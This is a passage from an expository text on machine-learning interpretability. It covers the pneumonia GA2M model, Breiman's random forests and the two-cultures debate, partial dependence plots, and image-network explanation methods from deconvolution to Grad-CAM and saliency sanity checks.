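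The asthma graph showed lower risk for patients with asthma, as expected. An expert can correct this by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Training adjusts each term to average zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't change the average score. A neural network has no single part that an expert could remove this way.

Setting the asthma term to zero removes asthma's effect on the model's predictions, but doctors believe untreated asthma patients are at higher risk than average. Correcting the model fully would require a positive score. That score would have to come from medical knowledge or other data, because the records contain too few, if any, asthma patients who went without hospital care.

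Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training. Other inputs, such as wheezing, are likely to be more common in people with asthma. Without the asthma column, the model could attribute some of the same benefit to those inputs, and the error would be harder to find. Keeping the column during training collects more of the effect in one graph, which an expert can then change.

Whether to change the asthma pattern depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer might want to predict how many patients will survive under existing treatment, and the pattern would make that prediction more accurate. The same pattern is dangerous in a model used to decide who gets the treatment.

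### How accurate the readable model was

Caruana and colleagues used the same 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients as the 1997 study. They also used the method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The data set for this was much larger, with 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 inputs.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
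|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On the pneumonia data, GA2M had the highest AUC, ahead of both black boxes, but the differences are small. With 451 deaths in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, although comparing models on the same patients is somewhat more precise. On the larger problem, GA2M practically tied with boosted trees.

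The table doesn't include a neural network, the type of model that the group had rejected. Caruana and colleagues write that the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on this data set, which would put them at roughly 0.86, about level with GA2M. Caruana also wrote in 2017 that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old networks. The claim is plausible, but neither source gives the networks' AUC, so readers can't check it against a published figure.

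If that is right, choosing logistic regression over the networks had lowered AUC by about 0.02 on the first data set, compared with 0.09 on the second. Most of the loss on the first may have come from how the researchers prepared the inputs. For logistic regression, experts had divided each numerical input into ranges, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave GA2M the same ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its 0.014 lead over logistic regression. The more flexible curves therefore seem to have mattered more than the pairs of inputs.

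### The limits of reading 56 graphs

The pneumonia model is easier to inspect than a network but still a lot to read. Caruana and colleagues had room to print only 28 of its 56 graphs, and they recommend showing the full set as a scrollable list with extra information about each input. They did not test whether doctors could read such a list and find the mistakes. The 1997 regression, with nine inputs, came closer to the 1995 aim of a model that a physician could work out on paper.

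The model for patients returning to hospital has 4,456 terms, more than anyone would read in full, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each added to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four were counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the previous year. This ranking explains one prediction well, but an expert looking for dangerous patterns would still have to search through thousands of graphs.

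A single graph may also show only part of an input's effect. Age has its own curve in the pneumonia model but also appears in the pair terms with cancer and with breathing rate. To see how age affects the model's prediction for a patient with cancer, a reader has to add the curve and the heat maps together. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing a correlated input could change the graphs, and that the graphs show how the model makes its predictions, not what causes patients to die.

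The asthma rule stood out because it was surprising even to people without medical training. A subtler error could look reasonable. Suppose a disease would triple the odds of death without hospital care, but intensive treatment reduces the increase to 20%. The graph would show a slightly raised risk, as a doctor would expect, so nobody would have a reason to correct it. The model would still underestimate the danger of sending those patients home.

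## Breiman's comparison of single trees and random forests

The Pittsburgh pneumonia group accepted some loss of accuracy to get a model that people could read. In 2001 Leo Breiman, who had written CART with three colleagues, urged statisticians to put accuracy first, though he knew how useful a readable model could be. In the late 1970s, as a consultant studying delays in criminal trials, he grew a large decision tree from Colorado's court records and explained it to a gathering of the state's judges. One split separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

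Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. By 2001 he had spent years developing methods that predicted better than single trees but were much harder to interpret.

### Why averaging helps unstable trees

Trees are unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test-set error. In the table of 14 Saturdays, removing one morning was enough to change the first question, and everything further down a tree depends on that question. This instability is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from reading the tree, but it is useful for prediction, because trees that differ make partly different mistakes, and averaging can cancel some of them out.

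*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". Given a table of 1,000 cases, the program draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It grows a tree on this sample, then repeats the process, typically 50 times. It averages the trees' predictions if the target is a number, and takes the most common prediction if the target is a class.

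Suppose a house is worth 200 (in thousands of dollars) and three trees predict 180, 200 and 250. Their squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, an average of 967. The average prediction is 210, which has a squared error of 100. The difference between the two errors always equals the variance of the predictions, here 867, so the squared error of the average prediction can never exceed the average squared error of the individual predictions. Averaging helps more when the trees disagree more, and does not help when they all make the same prediction.

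Voting can improve accuracy even more, but it can also reduce it. Suppose 90% of patients with certain symptoms recover, and 60% of the trees predict recovery for them. A tree chosen at random will be right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The vote will always be for recovery, so it will be right 90% of the time, which is the best any model could do. But if only 40% of the trees predicted recovery, a single tree would be right 42% of the time and the vote 10%.

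On a simulated problem where the lowest possible error was 14%, a single tree had an error of 29.1%. Bagging ten trees reduced it to 21.8% and bagging 25 reduced it to 19.4%, after which adding more made almost no difference. On the same problem, bagging left the error at 26.1% for nearest-neighbour models, whose predictions barely change from one sample to another. Breiman acknowledged that bagged trees lose the "simple and interpretable structure" of a single tree.

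### How a random forest is built

Bagged trees still resemble each other. If one input predicts much better than the rest, the first question in nearly every tree will use it, and the trees will make many of the same mistakes. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) made the trees less alike by adding a second source of randomness. Before each question, the program picks a few inputs at random and chooses the best question that uses only those. It doesn't prune the trees. Breiman credited earlier work by Yali Amit and Donald Geman, who had grown trees in a similar way to recognise handwriting.

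Breiman proved an upper limit on a forest's error:

error ≤ *ρ*(1 − *s*²)/*s*²

Here *s* is the strength of the trees, meaning the average share of votes for the right class minus the share for its closest rival. *ρ* measures how much the trees' mistakes coincide. If the right class gets 80% of the votes on average and the only other class gets 20%, *s* is 0.6. With *ρ* at 0.2 the limit is 36%, and halving *ρ* halves it to 18%. Real errors are usually much lower, as Breiman acknowledged, but the formula shows that a forest needs trees that are individually good and err on different cases.

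The two aims conflict, because considering more inputs for each question makes the trees both stronger and more alike. On sonar data with 60 inputs, strength stopped rising at about four inputs per question while the correlation between trees kept increasing, so the error was lowest at around four to eight inputs.

A forest can be accurate even if its individual trees are inaccurate. In one simulation with ten classes and 1,000 inputs that were each only slightly informative, the average tree was wrong 60% of the time and the forest 2.8% of the time. The lowest possible error was 1.0%. On a standard set of printed capital letters, the average tree had an error of 19.8% and the forest had an error of 3.5%.

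This is why nobody can understand a forest by reading one of its trees. A pruned CART tree was wrong on 12.4% of the same letters, so a tree taken from the forest is a worse model than one grown to be used alone, and it casts only one of the forest's hundred votes. To follow a single prediction, a reader would have to trace a hundred paths, many of which reach the same answer through different questions, and then count the votes.

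### Error rates on ten data sets

In his paper addressed to statisticians, Breiman compared random forests with single CART trees on ten data sets. For the first five in the table, he held back a random 10% of the cases for testing and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The other five came with their own test sets.

| Data set | Error of single tree | Error of forest | Share of the tree's errors removed |
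|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 11.2% | 5.5% | 51% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Soybean | 8.6% | 5.7% | 34% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Space shuttle | 0.062% | 0.007% | 89% |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% | 37% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |

The random forest had a lower error rate than the single tree on all ten data sets, but the difference varied widely. The single tree misclassified 109 more digits per 1,000 in the digit data and 11 more people per 1,000 in the diabetes data. The largest relative gain was on the shuttle data, where the forest made one error and the tree made nine among 14,500 test cases.

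On the diabetes data the gap is very small, and even that difference may be uncertain. Eight of the ten single-tree figures are identical to those in the 1996 paper, so the two columns may come from different random splits, and that paper gave a standard error of 0.4 points for the diabetes figure. Breiman had suggested in 1996 that bagging helped so little here because the error was probably already close to the lowest achievable with these inputs. The best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had an error of 22.3%. Always predicting "no diabetes" would be wrong 34.9% of the time, so the single tree had already achieved most of the possible reduction in error.

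The table also doesn't show how forests compare with readable trees, because Breiman didn't report how large the trees were. A tree needs at least 26 leaves to be able to predict all 26 letters, and an accurate one probably needs far more. Some of the trees that were less accurate than the forests may have been too big to deserve the A+ that Breiman gave trees for interpretability.

Breiman rated forests above single trees for prediction but below them for interpretability, giving forests an A+ and an F respectively. On all four data sets for which the earlier comparison also supplied test sets, the forest ranked first against 18 other classifiers, and the next best had an average rank of 7.3. From such results he concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, so simple, interpretable models are not the most accurate. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor,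 the preference for simpler explanations. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why."

The grades are Breiman's opinion, and another of his experiments shows that they don't apply to every problem. On the congressional voting records, a forest using all 16 votes had an error of 4.1%. A forest using only the fourth vote, on physicians' fees, is in effect Holte's one-question rule, and it had an error of 4.3%.

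### The hepatitis patients

Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians worked with "data models". They assumed a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, estimated the weights, and drew conclusions from them. These conclusions are about the formula, so they may be wrong about nature if the formula describes it badly, however easy they are to read. Test-set accuracy is evidence of how well a model describes nature, so Breiman argued that people would learn more by analysing an accurate black box than by reading an inaccurate formula.

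Breiman's main example was a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 inputs for each patient. Predicting that every patient survived gives an error rate of 20.6%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression and 12.3% for a random forest. These rates correspond to about 32, 27 and 19 mistakes.

To find out which inputs mattered in the regression, Breiman first divided each weight by its standard error, as most analysts would. Inputs 7 and 11 ranked highest. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, these are loss of appetite and "spiders" (small spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin). A regression using only these two had an error of 22.9%, higher than the error from predicting that every patient would survive.

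A forest has no weights to inspect, so Breiman measured importance by shuffling, a method now known as permutation importance. Each tree has some patients that were not in its training sample. The program takes one input, say albumin, and randomly exchanges its values among those patients, leaving the rest of their records unchanged. This breaks the link between albumin and who died. The program then runs the altered records through the trees and counts the mistakes. If the forest's error rises from 12 patients in 100 to 18, the importance of albumin is a 50% rise in error. An input that the forest doesn't use will score about zero.

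Two inputs stood out, number 12 (ascites, or fluid in the abdomen) and number 17 (albumin, a blood protein). Breiman grew forests on each of them alone. Both forests had an error of 14.3%, and using the two inputs together was no better. He concluded that either input alone supplied virtually all the predictive power. That slightly overstates the result, because the full forest's error was two percentage points lower. Either input alone gave about three-quarters of the full forest's improvement over predicting that every patient would survive.

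Breiman suspected that the regression had missed ascites and albumin because they are highly correlated. If two inputs carry the same information, a regression can divide the weight between them in many ways that fit almost equally well, so each weight is uncertain and neither input looks important. But when he ran the regression again without one or the other, the results hardly changed.

A more likely explanation is that there were too many inputs for too few patients. A regression on ascites alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than that of the regression on all 19 inputs. Since ascites is a yes/no input, this model amounts to another one-question rule, and it made only about five more mistakes than the forest in 155 patients. However, Breiman used the forest's results to choose ascites, so the rule's accuracy partly depended on the forest.

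The error rates are rough. A forest given only a yes/no input has no more information than the regression does, yet their error rates were 14.3% and 15.7%. The difference may come from the handling of missing values. SCI2S's *Hepatitis data set* lists only 80 of the 155 records as complete, and Breiman didn't explain how he filled the gaps.

The correlation between ascites and albumin had misled an earlier analysis. A Stanford physician, Peter Gregory, had selected four inputs as important, including ascites. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples. None of the four was selected in more than 60% of the samples, so Diaconis and Efron warned against taking the selection too seriously. Breiman pointed out that ascites and albumin can stand in for each other. Once a model includes one, the other adds little and tends to be left out. Each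 is therefore selected less often than its importance warrants. One or the other was selected in seven of the ten samples that Diaconis and Efron had printed.

Shuffling, by contrast, gives both inputs in such a pair high scores, because trees in the forest use both and shuffling either one increases the error. These scores can also mislead, because a reader might expect two important inputs to predict better than one. In the diabetes data, Breiman found that predicting from the highest-scoring input alone gave an error of 29.7%, and adding another high-scoring input reduced it only to 29.4%. Shuffling one of two correlated inputs can also create patients with unlikely combinations of values, much as Trepan did, in which case the score partly measures how the forest handles unrealistic cases.

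### Partial dependence plots

Permutation importance shows how much a forest relies on an input but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the prediction. Jerome Friedman, who co-wrote CART with Breiman, introduced partial dependence plots to show this. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) is mainly about boosted trees, but Friedman noted that the plots work on any black box because they need only its predictions.

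To plot the effect of age on a predicted risk, the program sets everybody's age to 40, leaves their other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for 41, 42 and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. For an input *x*₁, the height of the curve at a value *a* is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*a*, the other inputs of case *i*),

where *f* is the model and the sum runs over all *N* training cases. Friedman averaged over everyone, and not only over people who really were 40, so that the curve wouldn't pick up the effects of other things that change with age.

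If the model is additive, the curves describe it completely. Friedman tested this on two data sets by comparing a purely additive version of his boosted trees with versions that could combine inputs. He measured the average error as a share of the error from predicting the same value for every case. For the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers, the best additive version scored 0.60 and the best version overall 0.57, so the additive model was nearly as accurate. For the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, where the inputs worked in combination, the figures were 0.57 and 0.43. Gallium made very little difference to the prediction when zirconium was at its lowest, but its effect grew as zirconium increased. A plot with both inputs clearly showed this pattern, which separate curves could not have shown.

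In the worst case, a curve can hide an input's effect completely, for the same reason that a residual plot can miss a product of two inputs. Suppose the model is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, and *x*₂ is +1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. Changing *x*₁ from 0 to 5 raises half the predictions by 5 and lowers the other half by 5. But at any value *x*₁ = *a*, half the predictions are *a* and half are −*a*, so their average is 0 and the plot for *x*₁ is a flat line, just as it would be for an input that the model ignores.

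Friedman wrote that a partial dependence curve also describes a product completely. This is usually right, because the curve for *x*₁ in the product *x*₁*x*₂ is *x*₁ multiplied by the average of *x*₂. If *x*₂ averaged 0.5, the plot would be a line with a slope of 0.5. The claim fails when the average is zero.

Two checks can reveal this failure if the analyst thinks to make them. Shuffling *x*₁ would increase the error sharply, so an input with high importance and a flat curve is a warning sign. Friedman also suggested drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen settings of the other inputs and comparing these curves with the average. Here some would rise and others would fall.

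### The Rashomon effect

Breiman's other argument against interpreting simple models was that there are usually many different models of one kind with about the same, nearly minimal, error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories.

His simplest example was a regression limited to five of 30 inputs. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. No input appeared in all three, so scientists who found different equations would reach different conclusions about which inputs matter. He had seen the same thing with trees, when he removed a few cases, and with neural networks. He once trained a small network 100 times on data with only three inputs, starting from different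 random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions that had about equal test-set error but each gave a different picture.

Simplifying a model can make it less stable. Analysts often cut a medical regression from 15 inputs to four so that people can read it, but after a slight change in the data, the same procedure may well choose a different four. Breiman's remedy was to average many models. In a study of toxic chemicals by Arena and colleagues, an average of many four-input regressions was more stable and significantly more accurate than a single one, but it was no longer a four-input model.

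The effect is a good reason to distrust any one model's explanation of the data, but it doesn't show that readable models are less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, later used it to argue that where many models are about equally good, a simple one is likely to be among them. The effect also applies to black boxes. Bruce Hoadley, who commented on Breiman's paper, pointed out that if an input is important in one accurate model, there may be an equally accurate one that doesn't use it. For example, a random forest grown on the hepatitis data without albumin could rely on ascites instead. An importance score therefore measures how much one forest relies on an input, and is only indirect evidence about the disease.

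### The objections of Cox and Efron

The journal printed Breiman's paper with four comments. The most critical came from David Cox, a British statistician whose model of survival times Breiman had mentioned as a default in medicine. Cox accepted that a purely empirical black box is sometimes best, for example for short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings. But he objected that people often need predictions "under quite different conditions from the data". He asked how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Holding back some of the existing records can't test an answer, because nobody in them lived under the new policy.

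The asthma rule in the pneumonia study had the same problem, and Breiman's advice to judge models by their test-set accuracy would have favoured keeping it.

In the rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox about such cases. When data are lacking and someone has to make a decision, he wrote, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. He disagreed that this justified using data models for everything. Cox had also called Breiman's picture of statistics a caricature, since good statisticians choose and check their models with care. Breiman answered that people who run standard software outnumber these careful statisticians by at least 100 to 1.

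Efron, who had analysed the hepatitis data with Diaconis, wrote that Breiman's paper looked at first glance like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle", and still did at second glance. His first rule was that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily pick favourable examples or put less work into the "dull old standard". His second was that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones.

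The hepatitis example partly supports the first rule. Breiman's main comparison gave the regression all 19 inputs. When he later tried it with only one, the regression closed a third of the gap to the forest. Efron also re-examined the bootstrap results. Ascites or albumin had appeared in 60% of the samples, but input 19, the result of a tissue examination, had appeared in 59% by itself. By that measure, the pair was hardly more important than input 19, to which the forest did not give the same prominence.

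Efron argued more broadly that prediction alone is seldom enough. A post office needs only to read addresses, but Gregory had also wanted to understand hepatitis. Breiman replied that the more accurate a model is, the more we can trust the inputs it identifies as important. He added that physicists had moved from Newton's equations to harder ones because those were more accurate. He also noted that a random forest has only one tuning parameter, but conceded that "importance" still had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

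Statisticians were still divided 20 years later. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, sided with Cox and Efron. Testing on held-back data assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones, and Kass considered this reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings". Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, thought Breiman was right about flexible predictive methods for complex problems, and agreed with him that even logistic regression is not so easy to understand once it has several inputs.

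Hoadley's comment offered a direct counterexample to the Occam dilemma. He worked at Fair, Isaac, a company that had produced credit scores since the 1960s, and its clients, lawyers and regulators insisted on models they could follow. On one data set he had built an additive model he called the Fat Scorecard, with 27 inputs and 162 weights, which slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. He also had test data from one, two and three years later, which is rare, and the Fat Scorecard beat a more traditional scorecard with fewer inputs in all three years. However, Hoadley was describing his employer's product, and the comparison with the network covers only one data set.

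Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method seemed to be an exception, and that in credit rating and stock prediction interpretability was "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He described a computer scientist who managed money using the predictions of large neural networks. To explain the networks to clients, the man fitted trees to their inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he told Breiman. The trees were surrogate models like Trepan's, but Breiman did not say how closely they matched the networks, so it is unclear how often they misrepresented what the networks had done.

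## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM: changing an image network to make it visible

A doctor can understand a decision tree that splits on a patient's albumin level because albumin means something to them. The individual inputs to an image classifier have no such meaning. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph is a list of 150,528 brightness values, and testing any one of them is useless for finding a dog that could be anywhere in the picture.

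In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every other approach in the ImageNet contest, in which programs learn from 1.3 million photographs and sort new ones into 1,000 categories. The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose right category is not among a program's five best guesses. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, report a top-5 error of 16.4% for a group of five such networks and 26.2% for the best entry of any other type. According to Bau, the result convinced researchers that they could gain a lot of accuracy by using networks whose internal variables nobody had designed to be interpretable.

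The losing methods typically fed hand-designed measurements of the image into a simple classifier, and they weren't readable either. The ten-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a readable model would have lost. A short tree or an additive model working on raw pixels would presumably have done much worse.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Further layers apply filters to these maps, and pooling layers in between shrink them. The last layers are fully connected, so every unit has a separate weight for every value in the layer below. In Zeiler and Fergus's version, the first fully connected layer alone has about 37.7 million weights, far too many to draw the way small networks were drawn.

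### Pictures that improved a network

Zeiler and Fergus drew what activated the network's units instead of drawing its weights. To see what had activated one unit in one photograph, they set all the other values in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards. The pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so the program recorded where each of those values came from and later put it back there. It then set negative values to zero, applied the layer's filters in reverse, and repeated these steps until it reached the pixels. The result resembles a fragment of the original photograph.

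"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" showed reconstructions of each feature map's nine strongest responses next to the matching pieces of the photographs. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer maps to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Nine photographs that activated one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to the grass behind the objects.

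The same pictures revealed two faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and its second layer contained artefacts because those filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the step from four pixels to two. A single network's top-5 error then fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, and its top-1 error, which counts only the best guess, from 40.5% to 38.4%.

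Visualisation therefore helped to raise accuracy, although some of the gain may have come from Zeiler and Fergus rejoining the middle layers, which AlexNet's designers had split between two processors. The improved network was no easier to interpret than the original. Engineers could use the pictures to find faults, then check each repair against the error rate.

Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of a photograph with a grey square and recorded how the prediction changed. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if a ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to some lettering, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. A picture can therefore accurately show what activates one part of a network without showing what the prediction depends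 on.

### How a class activation map works

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rebuilt the end of the network so that anyone could trace its answer back to places in the image. They removed the fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps, and reduced each map to its average. A single linear layer then gives each category a score,

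*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*F*ₖ,

where *F*ₖ is the average of feature map *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that map for the category. Because an average is just a sum over positions divided by their number, one can also combine the maps first and average afterwards. The combined map is the class activation map:

*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

Here *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the value of feature map *k* at position (*x*, *y*). Suppose a network has two feature maps, each with 2 × 2 positions, and the weights for "dog" are 2 and −1.

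| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Class activation map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The network calculates the score from the two averages, as 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. The average of the class activation map is also 2, so the map divides the score exactly among the four positions. Most of the evidence for "dog" is in the top left, and the bottom right counts against it. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the photograph and coloured it as a heat map.

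A class activation map is exact only for the network's last step. The many earlier layers that produce the feature maps remain as opaque as before, so a reader can see where the evidence for "dog" is, but not whether it is fur, ears or a collar.

### What the change cost

After rebuilding three well-known networks, Zhou and colleagues trained them further on the ImageNet photographs and compared them with the originals.

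| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, two layers added | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" describes the usual loss in accuracy as 1–2%. The increases in top-5 error roughly fit that figure, except in the plain AlexNet, but top-1 error rose by 2.2 to 8.5 percentage points. AlexNet lost the most, and adding two convolutional layers before the averaging step recovered nearly three-quarters of its loss. Most of AlexNet's loss therefore came from removing layers without replacing them, and only the remainder could be due to the simpler ending.

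The original GoogLeNet already ended with an average and a linear layer, so its loss of accuracy has a different cause. Its maps had only 7 × 7 positions, and Zhou and colleagues removed several layers to get 14 × 14, which added 3.1 points of classification error. The sharper maps located objects better. When the network had to name an object and draw a box around it, its top-5 error was 43.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original.

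These networks were trained without bounding boxes. On the contest's test set, the best rebuilt network had a top-5 error of 37.1% at naming objects and drawing boxes around them. This was close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes, but a GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of only 26.7%.

### Grad-CAM leaves the network alone

Class activation maps work only on networks with this particular ending, so using them on other networks means rebuilding and retraining, which takes a lot of work. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced *Grad-CAM*, which draws similar maps for almost any existing convolutional network. "There typically exists a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity or interpretability," they wrote, and they gave class activation maps as an example of accepting lower performance for more transparency. They described Grad-CAM as "avoiding the interpretability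 vs. accuracy tradeoff" because it does not alter the network.

A network with fully connected layers has no single weight linking a feature map to a category. Grad-CAM estimates one from gradients. The gradient of the "dog" score with respect to one value in a feature map is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly, and backpropagation can calculate all the gradients in one pass. Grad-CAM averages them over the *Z* positions of each feature map *A*ₖ and uses the result as the weight of that map:

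*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

*L*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*x*, *y*))

The second formula sets negative values to zero, so that the map shows only evidence in favour of the category.

On the 2 × 2 example, raising any value in the first feature map by 1 raises the map's average by 0.25 and the "dog" score by 0.5. The gradient is therefore 0.5 at all four positions in the first map, and −0.25 at all four in the second. Grad-CAM's map is 2 in the top left, 1 in the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. This is the class activation map with negative values replaced by 0 and the rest divided by four, which doesn't change the colours. The two methods agree in this way on networks of the type Zhou and colleagues used.

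On other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation, because the gradient can differ between positions and averaging discards the differences. Suppose a category's score is the value of a feature map on the left of the image minus its value on the right. The gradients are +1 and −1, their average is 0, and the heat map is blank, although the score depends entirely on that feature map. Averaging can similarly hide an effect in partial dependence plots.

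Selvaraju and colleagues tested both approaches on the VGG-16 network. Rebuilding it for class activation maps raised its top-1 classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%, while Grad-CAM left the network unchanged. Grad-CAM located objects about as well as class activation maps, with a slightly lower top-1 localisation error (56.5% against 57.2%) and a slightly higher top-5 error (46.4% against 45.1%).

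### From one trade-off to another

Grad-CAM is a post-hoc explanation and doesn't make the network itself readable. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged a different trade-off, between how easy a picture is to interpret and how faithful it is to the network. They measured faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images, as Zeiler and Fergus had done, and checking whether the patches that changed the score most were also the brightest on the heat map. The rank correlation was low at 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement, though it was higher than for the older methods they tried.

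Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied them by the output of guided backpropagation, a method from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation calculates how each pixel affects a unit but discards negative signals as it works backward through the network, which gives sharp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM shows a cat's stripes and pointed ears where Grad-CAM shows a blob over the cat.

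In one study, 43 online workers saw pictures made for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it was. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. In a second study, 54 workers compared pictures from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet when both networks had given the same correct answer. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

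Heat maps could also expose the kind of misleading pattern that worried the pneumonia researchers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It was right on 82% of test pictures, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. Without heat maps, they could have found the problem by counting the men and women in the training pictures, but they would have had to suspect it first.

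### The sanity checks

A heat map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog looks convincing, but it might do so whatever the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. ("Saliency map" is a general name for pictures that highlight the important parts of an input.)

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change. The second test trained a new network on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its heat maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

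| Method | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much each pixel affects the score | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by averaged gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without the negative signals | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
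| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed as the image fades in from a blank, multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same image of a bird for a trained network and for one with random weights. Its images also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a learned model. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance using a network with one convolutional layer. Where an image is uniform, the filter responds the same way at neighbouring positions, so the gradient is the same at every pixel there. The gradient changes only where the brightness changes, so edges stand out whatever the weights are.

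For the two methods with mixed results, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the category, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so they stay at 0 in the map whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape remains visible. An analyst could easily mistake the result for a real explanation.

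The failure of Guided Grad-CAM also casts doubt on the human studies, which used that version. Adebayo and colleagues note that a picture that ignores a network's weights may still depend on its architecture. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different architectures, so the workers who preferred VGG-16 may have been responding to how its pictures looked rather than to anything the network had learned.

### Replies to the checks

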